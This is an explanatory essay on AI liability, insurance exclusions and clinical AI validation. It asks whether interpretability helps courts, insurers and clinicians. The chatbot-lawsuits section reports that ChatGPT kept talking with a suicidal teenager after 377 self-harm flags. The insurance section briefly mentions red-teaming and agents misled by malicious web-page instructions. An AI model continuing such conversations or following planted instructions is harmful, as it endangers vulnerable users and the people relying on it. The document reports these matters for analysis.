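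Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla expected to pay at most $172 million because a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages. The plaintiffs read the agreement differently. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla was expected to appeal. Before the trial, it had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

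### How European law does without an explanation

Few injured people can afford to litigate for years and hire a hacker. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is meant to help them by giving them a right to evidence and several presumptions in their favour, though they still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet.

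Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The most important presumption for AI applies when a claimant has received the evidence but technical or scientific complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court presumes it. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants don't have to explain what about the system makes proof so hard.

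Suppose the delivery robot that broke a man's wrist had gone on sale in 2027, and he sued its developer.

1. He produces his hospital records and the two passers-by who saw the robot hit him while he was crouching. This makes the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose the robot's log, its replays of the accident and its test reports on low figures at dusk.
3. He argues that running into a person on a pavement is an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the court agrees, it presumes a defect. It also presumes the causal link if a broken wrist is typical of the harm such a defect would do.
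4. The developer replies that the robot worked properly and that a dirty lens was to blame. To refute this directly, he might have to show how the network came to label him a bag.
5. He tells the court that this is too difficult for him, and points to the replay in which the robot braked for a standing man. That makes a defect likely, so the court presumes one.
6. The developer can still try to prove that the presumption is wrong.

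The developer might also point out that the company running the robots had raised their speed. That would not reduce what the developer owed the man, because under the Directive the maker's liability isn't lowered when a third party helped cause the harm. The developer or its insurer would have to try to recover a share from the other company afterwards. Under the same rule, Tesla would have owed the victims in Florida the full $129 million in compensation rather than a third of it. The Directive itself doesn't provide for punitive damages.

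### When the mechanism could decide a case

Internal mechanisms still matter under these presumptions, but a different party needs to know them. After step 5, the developer would benefit from an account of what the network did if it showed that the label came from the dirty lens and that a clean lens would have prevented the accident. An interpretability tool reliable enough to convince a court might therefore help defendants more than claimants.

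Two common defences could also depend on how the system failed. One is that no safer design existed. In Florida, jurors must consider the state of the art when the product was made. Tesla said that its car had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. Braking for everything outside the car's lane would have made the car stop for hazards that weren't there, perhaps causing other crashes. If Tesla is right, the video was weaker evidence than it looked, because a system that detected the Tahoe might still not detect objects reliably enough to control the brakes.

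That argument depends on how the software worked, but Tesla's engineers could explain which parts were connected without any interpretability research. To answer the argument, the plaintiffs would have needed to know how often the shadow mode raised false alarms, which an expert can count from recorded drives. Knowledge of the network itself might help where a claimant has to propose an alternative design. An expert who knew that a network recognised vehicles mainly by their rear lights could propose training it on more vehicles seen from the side. But the expert would still have to retrain the network and test it to show that the change worked.

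A company's other defence is that nobody could have known about the fault. The Directive allows this if the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the company itself knew. This is probably where interpretability could matter most to victims. Once researchers have published a method that reveals a certain kind of hidden fault, a developer who didn't use it will struggle to argue that the fault was undiscoverable. The robot's network, for example, recognises people mainly by a head well above the ground, which would be a hidden fault if nobody had tested the network on crouching figures. But a developer who did look inside its network and found nothing would have better evidence for its defence.

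Such cases may be uncommon. Tesla had a federal recommendation and a log showing many strikeouts, and the robot's developer had its own test reports. When a company has such warnings, its lawyers will struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable, and the victim does not need to look inside the network.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

A chatbot's event record is often much easier to get because the user has a copy. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They claimed defective design and failure to warn, as the plaintiffs in Miami did, and pleaded each claim under both strict liability and negligence.

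The Raines rely mainly on Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet ChatGPT kept responding to him. They say that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to end such conversations, and that the company cut safety testing short to release its GPT-4o model before a competitor's launch. They would have to prove these allegations, using transcripts, flags and company documents. OpenAI has responded much as Tesla did, saying that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times.

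On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An engineer would want to know why, in order to repair them, but the admission alone may be enough for the plaintiffs. As in Miami, causation is harder to establish. The court will have to judge what part the chatbot played in Adam's death, and knowing what happened inside the model would do little to show what was happening in his life.

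American courts are still working out whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The European Directive avoids this dispute by explicitly covering software, and also covers medically recognised psychological harm.

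In a different kind of case, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A court can decide whether a company misled the public by comparing the company's promises with what its product did and what its staff knew. California's later suit, over a break-in by OpenAI's agents, concerns the company's safeguards.

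### What injured people want

Angulo and the victim's sister, Neima Benavides, told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla in a confidential settlement. They wanted the public to know how they believed the company had deceived them.

Research on medical injuries suggests that this is common. For *Why do people sue doctors?* (The Lancet, 1994), Vincent, Young and Phillips surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action in Britain. About nine in ten wanted an explanation, and as many wanted to prevent the same thing from happening to others. About two-thirds wanted money. Many also wanted staff to account for their actions. Some had received explanations before they sued, but they considered fewer than 15% of these satisfactory. Insensitive treatment after the injury also contributed to the decision to sue.

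The survey covered only people who had already gone to a lawyer, and some may have been reluctant to say that they wanted money. It also concerned doctors, whom patients usually meet in person. Still, the respondents described quite clearly the explanation they wanted, which was an honest account of how and why the injury had happened and an assurance that others had learned from it. Engineers may need to understand the mechanism to learn from an injury, but the victim mainly needs to be able to believe what they say.

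Few victims of AI failures seem to get this much. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. In 51% of cases, those responsible said something publicly, such as an apology or an explanation. Only 15% of cases led to any remedy for the people harmed, and 6% led to compensation. In 4%, someone withdrew the product or feature. The small percentages are rough, because a language model did most of the classification and agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a sample. The database also draws mainly on news reports, which tend to miss private settlements like McGee's.

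The response may also depend on who was harmed. In their study of another incident database, Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that when those responsible did acknowledge a harm, they tended to respond more substantially to organisations than to individual users, for example with a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

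## The generative AI exclusions of 2026: what insurers need

When a company has to compensate somebody its AI system has harmed, the money often comes from an insurer. Many American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays if their work or products injure people or damage property, and also covers harms such as defamation. For years these policies did not mention AI, so they covered the losses it caused although nobody had priced them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*

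In January 2026 insurers got a standard way to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, wrote the new optional clauses, and most general liability insurers build their policies on its model wordings. An insurer that uses one of these clauses needs to know only that the harm came from AI, not why the AI system failed.

### What the clauses exclude

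Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of three clauses:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

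All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The definition covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", including text, images and code (quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

Lyons expects disputes over how broadly these words apply. Suppose the company that runs the delivery robots has a policy with CG 40 47. The network that mistook a crouching man for a bag produces labels, and it is unclear whether a label is a "response". If a programmer had used a language model to write some of the braking code, the insurer might also argue that the broken wrist arose out of that. A court could settle both questions from the policy's wording and the company's development records, without looking inside the network.

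Some insurers wrote their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's is meant for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, and it bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, Berkley could refuse a claim because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved, even if it wasn't, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

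It is easier to count the insurers that have asked to use exclusions than the policies that contain them. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those that filed. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, cites an insurance seller's count of 2,369 state-level records of exclusions in force by the end of July. But a record doesn't show that any policy contains the exclusion. AIG obtained permission to use exclusions and said it had no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's clauses, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

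Other policies may still pay for some losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption when an AI logistics platform fails.

### The "black box" complaint

Insurers gave several reasons for the exclusions. AIG told regulators that claims would probably increase. Lam said that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a customer at all. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, gave the reason most closely related to interpretability. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Mosaic told the Financial Times that the outputs of large language models were too unpredictable for traditional underwriting, and called them "a black box".

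Mosaic was complaining about unpredictable outputs, not asking to see inside the model. An insurer can cover a system nobody understands if it knows how often the system fails and how much those failures cost. Car insurers, for example, set premiums for human drivers without knowing what happens in their brains.

The comparison with drivers has a serious weakness, though. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that people fall for scams too, but nobody updates all employees' minds at once. Their plan for insuring AI agents has contributors from insurers, AI companies and universities. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover and so has an interest in showing that AI is insurable.

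Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon likewise told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's AI agent, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused a thousand losses at once.

### A thousand insured firms

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in any given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year (1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million), whether the firms fail separately or all together.

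The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically strays from that average, depends on whether failures are independent. If they are, it is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3 million. If every failure comes from one shared model, everybody claims in one year out of 100 and nobody claims in the rest, so the standard deviation is $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $100 million.

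Real firms are probably somewhere in between. In the middle row below, each firm has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, and the shared model has a 0.1% chance of failing for everyone.

| Source of the failures | Expected yearly total | Standard deviation | Chance of a $1 billion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $10 million | $3 million | Practically zero |
| One-tenth of the risk shared | $10 million | $31 million | 1 in 1,000 |
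| All from one model | $10 million | $100 million | 1 in 100 |

Sharing only a tenth of the risk makes the spread ten times as wide. The spread matters because an insurer needs enough capital to survive a bad year. With independent failures, the total would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. With one shared model, the insurer would need $1 billion for a loss it expects once a century, and ten years of premiums at $10 million a year would cover a tenth of it. Selling more policies wouldn't help if the firms shared a model, because doubling the number of firms would double both the premiums and the standard deviation. With independent firms, the premiums would also double, but the standard deviation would grow by only about 41%.

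Insurers often say that they lack a loss history. In the independent case, they could build one quickly, because 1,000 firms would produce about ten claims a year. In the shared case, ten years of records would amount to only ten observations, with a 90% chance of no claims. An insurer that saw no claims might conclude that the risk was tiny.

Insurers more urgently need to know how much their customers depend on the same models. Trout and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply over 80% of the business market for models, but that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on them. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, quoted by CSIS, respondents said that underwriters collected little data even on whether customers used AI.

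A list of which firms use which model would still be only a rough guide to shared risk. It would overstate the risk for firms that have a backup model from another provider, or whose own safeguards catch the error. It could also miss some of the risk, since a single attack may work on models from different companies.

Knowing the internal mechanism could improve the estimate. If researchers found a flaw inside a model, they might be able to tell whether it would affect a bank's chatbot and a hospital's in the same way. But once they knew what triggered the flaw, the insurer could simply test the trigger on both systems. Interpretability would add most by finding flaws nobody had thought to test for.

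For now, insurers limit accumulated losses more crudely, by setting low maximum payouts or excluding failures that start with the model's provider. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes "widespread" ones.

### Setting a price without a loss history

Past losses are a poor guide to the size of the next loss. A chatbot that invented a refund rule cost Air Canada C$812, while Google faces a $110 million claim over an AI summary that falsely said a solar company was being sued. Past losses also become less relevant as models change.

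Trout and colleagues propose using tests instead. Their starting price is the likely cost of a failure multiplied by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI. Insurers would estimate the probability by running the customer's system on realistic tasks. To judge how costly a failure could be, they would use *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system do harm. For a team of agents, testers could also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others contain the damage.

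They also suggest what an underwriter should ask to see:

- whether the system deals with customers, and whether it acts or only recommends
- who supervises it, and how often people override it
- test results from before deployment and incident logs from after it
- records of changes, and of which data and tools the system can use

None of this requires an account of the model's internal computation, but the report's main precedent gives a reason to want one. When nuclear power was new, insurers estimated one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one every 20,000. The insurers had very little accident data, but they invested in inspections and engineering staff. Engineers can work out from a reactor's design how it might fail. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a large neural network, so insurers have to rely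 more on tests.

Standards can save each insurer from designing its own tests. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires certified systems to meet set scores in quarterly evaluations and to have safeguards against invented answers. ISO 42001, from the unrelated International Organization for Standardization, mainly covers how a company manages AI and sets no pass mark. The voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends tests but also sets no pass mark.

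Insurers that sell AI cover deal with what they don't know in different ways. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays when the system does worse, without having to establish why. Two specialists, AIUC and Armilla, insure companies for up to $50 million and $25 million respectively. AXA XL covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not firms that use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo, which began selling cover in January 2026, planned to insure firms that use other companies' models, but not those that customise them.

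Competition seems unlikely to lead insurers to check systems thoroughly. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reported that Testudo's policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits", which is attractive to customers. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow. Trout and colleagues reply that the best cyber insurers spend a much smaller share of their premiums on claims than the rest of the market. Some of that difference may come from insurers choosing safer customers rather than making customers safer.

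### Settling a claim

Once a loss has happened, the insurer has to decide whether the policy covers it. Suppose a bank's policy covers its chatbot but excludes failures that originate in the model the bank bought. The chatbot promises customers a fee waiver that doesn't exist. Trout and colleagues describe checks that would help a claims adjuster find the source:

1. Put the customers' questions to the model without the bank's instructions and software around it.
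2. Check any data the bank used to train the model further.
3. Look at the documents the chatbot retrieved before it answered.
4. See whether the bank's instructions pushed the model towards a bad answer.

If the model invents the waiver on its own, the exclusion probably applies. If it does so only after reading an outdated price list, the bank is at fault and the policy covers the loss. The adjuster can run this causal test only if the bank kept logs. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion effectively unenforceable without them.

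Even a good causal test may not settle the dispute. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Nick Studer of Marsh, an insurance broker, argued that AI will often be impossible to "unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. If a bank employee approved the false answer without reading it, the loss would not have happened without both the model's mistake and the employee's. The policy has to state which mistake counts when deciding whether the exclusion applies.

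For serious incidents, Trout and colleagues propose a fuller investigation. Investigators would reconstruct what the system received, what it did and which tools it called. They would look for root causes in the training data, the software around the model and the circumstances. They would also examine the company's decisions, such as whether it ignored warnings from tests. But evidence can disappear, for example when a web page with malicious instructions changes after an agent has read it. Lawyers may also prefer to suppress findings that could prove negligence.

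The proposal includes interpretability, under the name "neuroscience for AI", to find out why the model made its decisions. But the report calls this "unlikely to be practically feasible in the near-term". Researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are, and investigators would need extensive access to models whose developers want to protect trade secrets. A developer investigating its own model already has that access, so the access problem mainly affects insurers.

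### Forty losses or one

Insurers could use interpretability to decide whether several failures count as one event. Suppose a company's chatbot gives bad tax advice to 40 customers, and each loses $50,000. The company bears the first $100,000 of every event, and its insurer pays the rest up to $1 million per event. If the failures count as one event, the loss is $2 million and the insurer pays $1 million. If they count as 40 events, each loss is below $100,000 and the insurer pays nothing.

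After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts have often looked at whether losses were close in time and place, but that doesn't help much when copies of a model are answering questions in many places at once.

Logs would settle the easy cases, such as when all 40 answers drew on the same outdated document. Cases are harder when nothing in the logs explains the bad advice. Whether two wrong answers look alike may not show whether they share a cause, since even dissimilar errors can come from the same corrupted training data. Researchers might find an internal component that was active in both answers, switch it off, and see whether both errors disappeared. Retraining the model without the suspect data would be a more direct test, but for a large model it would usually cost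 far more than the claim.

That is a reasonable case for interpretability, but it depends on the contract. Any two answers from the same network share some of its internal mechanisms, so someone has to decide how much they must share to count as one event. Trout and colleagues suggest defining this in the policy, for instance by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset are a single loss. An insurer that did so would know what to ask researchers to look for. Their recommendations to insurers include logs, tests and structured incident reports, but not interpretability.

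### Recovering the money

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to recover the loss from whoever caused it. When an AI model caused the loss, the customer has often given up most of that right in its contract with the model provider. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other model providers offer comparable terms.

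If a firm pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $1 million because of it, its insurer can therefore recover at most $60,000 under such a contract. Even a perfect explanation of how the model works internally wouldn't raise that limit. The main exception is intellectual property, where several providers agree to protect their customers against claims. People outside the contract, such as an injured bystander, aren't bound by the limit, but they have to prove their case in court.

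Better evidence about what caused past losses might help customers negotiate higher limits. But CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few providers offer the most advanced models.

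## The Epic sepsis model: what clinicians needed from a tool that missed cases

Doctors and nurses seldom choose the AI systems their hospital installs, but many times a shift they have to decide whether to act on an alert, and whether to feel reassured when there isn't one. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that tries to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

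About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but developing sepsis is hard to recognise. Epic's model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold.

### An independent test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. The researchers used the hospital's records to compare the model's scores with what happened to the patients. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since those would have been too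 late to help.

Researchers often judge such a model by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team measured 63%.

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

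| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 830 | 6,100 | 12% |
| No alert | 1,700 | 29,800 | 5% |
| All hospitalisations | 2,500 | 35,900 | 7% |

Staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. A patient without an alert had a 5% chance of sepsis, compared with 7% for patients overall, so doctors could learn almost nothing from the absence of an alert.

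Epic and the Michigan team got different results partly because they measured different things. Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and Singh said "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis and had ordered them.

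Epic disputed the study. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical use.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic replaced the old definition of sepsis with a clinical one called Sepsis-3, and that the new model is trained on data from each hospital's own past patients.

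Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated Epic model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 82% and 92%, and this time Epic's own figures of 83% to 86% were close to the outside results. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 65% to 84%.

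To compare the four systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

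The figures in the last row apply only if staff see every score above the threshold. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, but that doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients fell ill within that hour and had no count available.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the Epic sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Published findings of poor performance had evidently not been enough to make every organisation switch.

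### Local figures, reasons or the mechanism

A hospital deciding whether to use the model, and at what threshold, mainly needed to know how well it worked on its own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A threshold chosen at one hospital can also fit another badly. At Emory's threshold of 37 (see the table above), the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally, but note that hospitals commonly install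 such tools without doing so.

Doctors could have used the same figures at the bedside. A doctor who knew that the first version missed two-thirds of cases would not have taken the lack of an alert as a good sign.

Giving a reason for each alert might have saved clinicians some time. A doctor who learned that a score had risen because of antibiotics she had ordered that morning could have dismissed the alert at once. That might have kept staff from ignoring alerts altogether, as the Therac-25's operators learned to do. But a reason that comes with an alert can't help a patient who never triggers one, and about 1,700 sepsis cases at Michigan triggered no alert.

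The first version was a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the list of weights could see that antibiotics were one of the inputs, and might then have asked how often the alerts came before the doctors' own suspicions. A hospital could have used the weights to decide which test to run, but only the test results could have shown how many patients the model missed, and neither step required interpretability research.

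Epic's repair also made the model harder to understand, because the second version combines many small decision trees instead of using a single list of weights. It performed better at all four health systems, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from the trees and how much from the new definition of sepsis or the local training.

### Heat maps and biased predictions

Many people have hoped that clinicians who can see the basis for a prediction will notice when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

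Each participant assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. In one example from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat map then highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

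| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% correct | 77.4% correct |
| Biased model | 61.7% correct | 63.9% correct |

Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% right. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding a heat map recovered about two of those points, which could be chance. The confidence interval for the heat map's effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 would be well below the 11.3 points lost. However, each clinician saw only three biased predictions, and people who use a tool for months may learn where it goes wrong.

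A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

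The type of explanation makes some difference. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones that compared it to typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of the effect.

### Written reasons from language models

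A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge more easily than a coloured patch on an X-ray. The model's *chain of thought* is the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists. Some worked alone. Others got one of three outputs from GPT-4, by then an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who got the list did not score significantly higher than those who worked alone.

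Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer in 30.4% of cases if they saw the reasoning and in 30.6% if they saw only the diagnosis. Only radiologists who saw the list did worse, giving the model's answer in 80.0% of cases.

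Most of the benefit seems to have come from radiologists accepting correct answers more often. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty, their answer matched the model's in 94.0% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with a bare diagnosis. This suggests they did not check the reasoning very closely, although some would have reached the right answer anyway. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned first (80% of cases rather than 75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format.

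Radiologists still benefit from accepting more correct answers. In this experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so they would have done better on average by deferring to it more. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes *over-reliance*, following an AI system when it is wrong, from *under-reliance*, overriding it when it is right. An explanation can reduce one without reducing the other.

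In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians in China diagnose patients with rare blood diseases three times: alone, after seeing ten suggestions from a ChatGPT model, and after reading its reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model's suggestions didn't include the correct disease, the physicians often failed to improve or got worse, even with its reasoning available.

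Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports an experiment by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions, in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

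The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with AI advice. Explanations led participants to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, their decisions became more accurate overall. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement on average.

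These experiments don't show whether a correct account of a model's internal mechanism would help. A heat map is a rough summary of what affected an output, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. A better account would remove one source of error, but the clinician would still have to read it, understand it and recognise what was wrong, often within a minute or two. Designs that make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own diagnosis first, reduce over-reliance but make a tool less convenient.

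### The case for validation, and the best reply

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a medical AI system's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies patients' moods. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is much weaker evidence that a treatment works than a careful trial. London would apply the same standard to AI and approve each system only for the task it was tested on.

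Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam added a more practical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map shows which part of an image mattered, but not which features of that part the model used. A doctor who sees the right area of the lung highlighted will tend to assume that the model picked up the same signs a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including at other hospitals, as a more direct way to make systems safe and trustworthy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes a similar view and cites the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in support.

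But a model can be accurate on average for bad reasons. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers on that experiment, gives the example of a dataset where doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn to associate being female with lower risk. Testing the model against the same diagnoses would count its mistakes as correct answers.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But a more readable model, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care when they had pneumonia. A hospital that relied on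 this pattern might have sent those patients home. The researchers decided against using the neural networks, which could have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

More validation on past records would not have exposed this danger, because the asthmatic patients really had died less often. Other hospitals probably gave them the same prompt care, so testing there might not have helped either. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have revealed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk. In this case, knowing what the model had learned changed what people did and may have saved lives.

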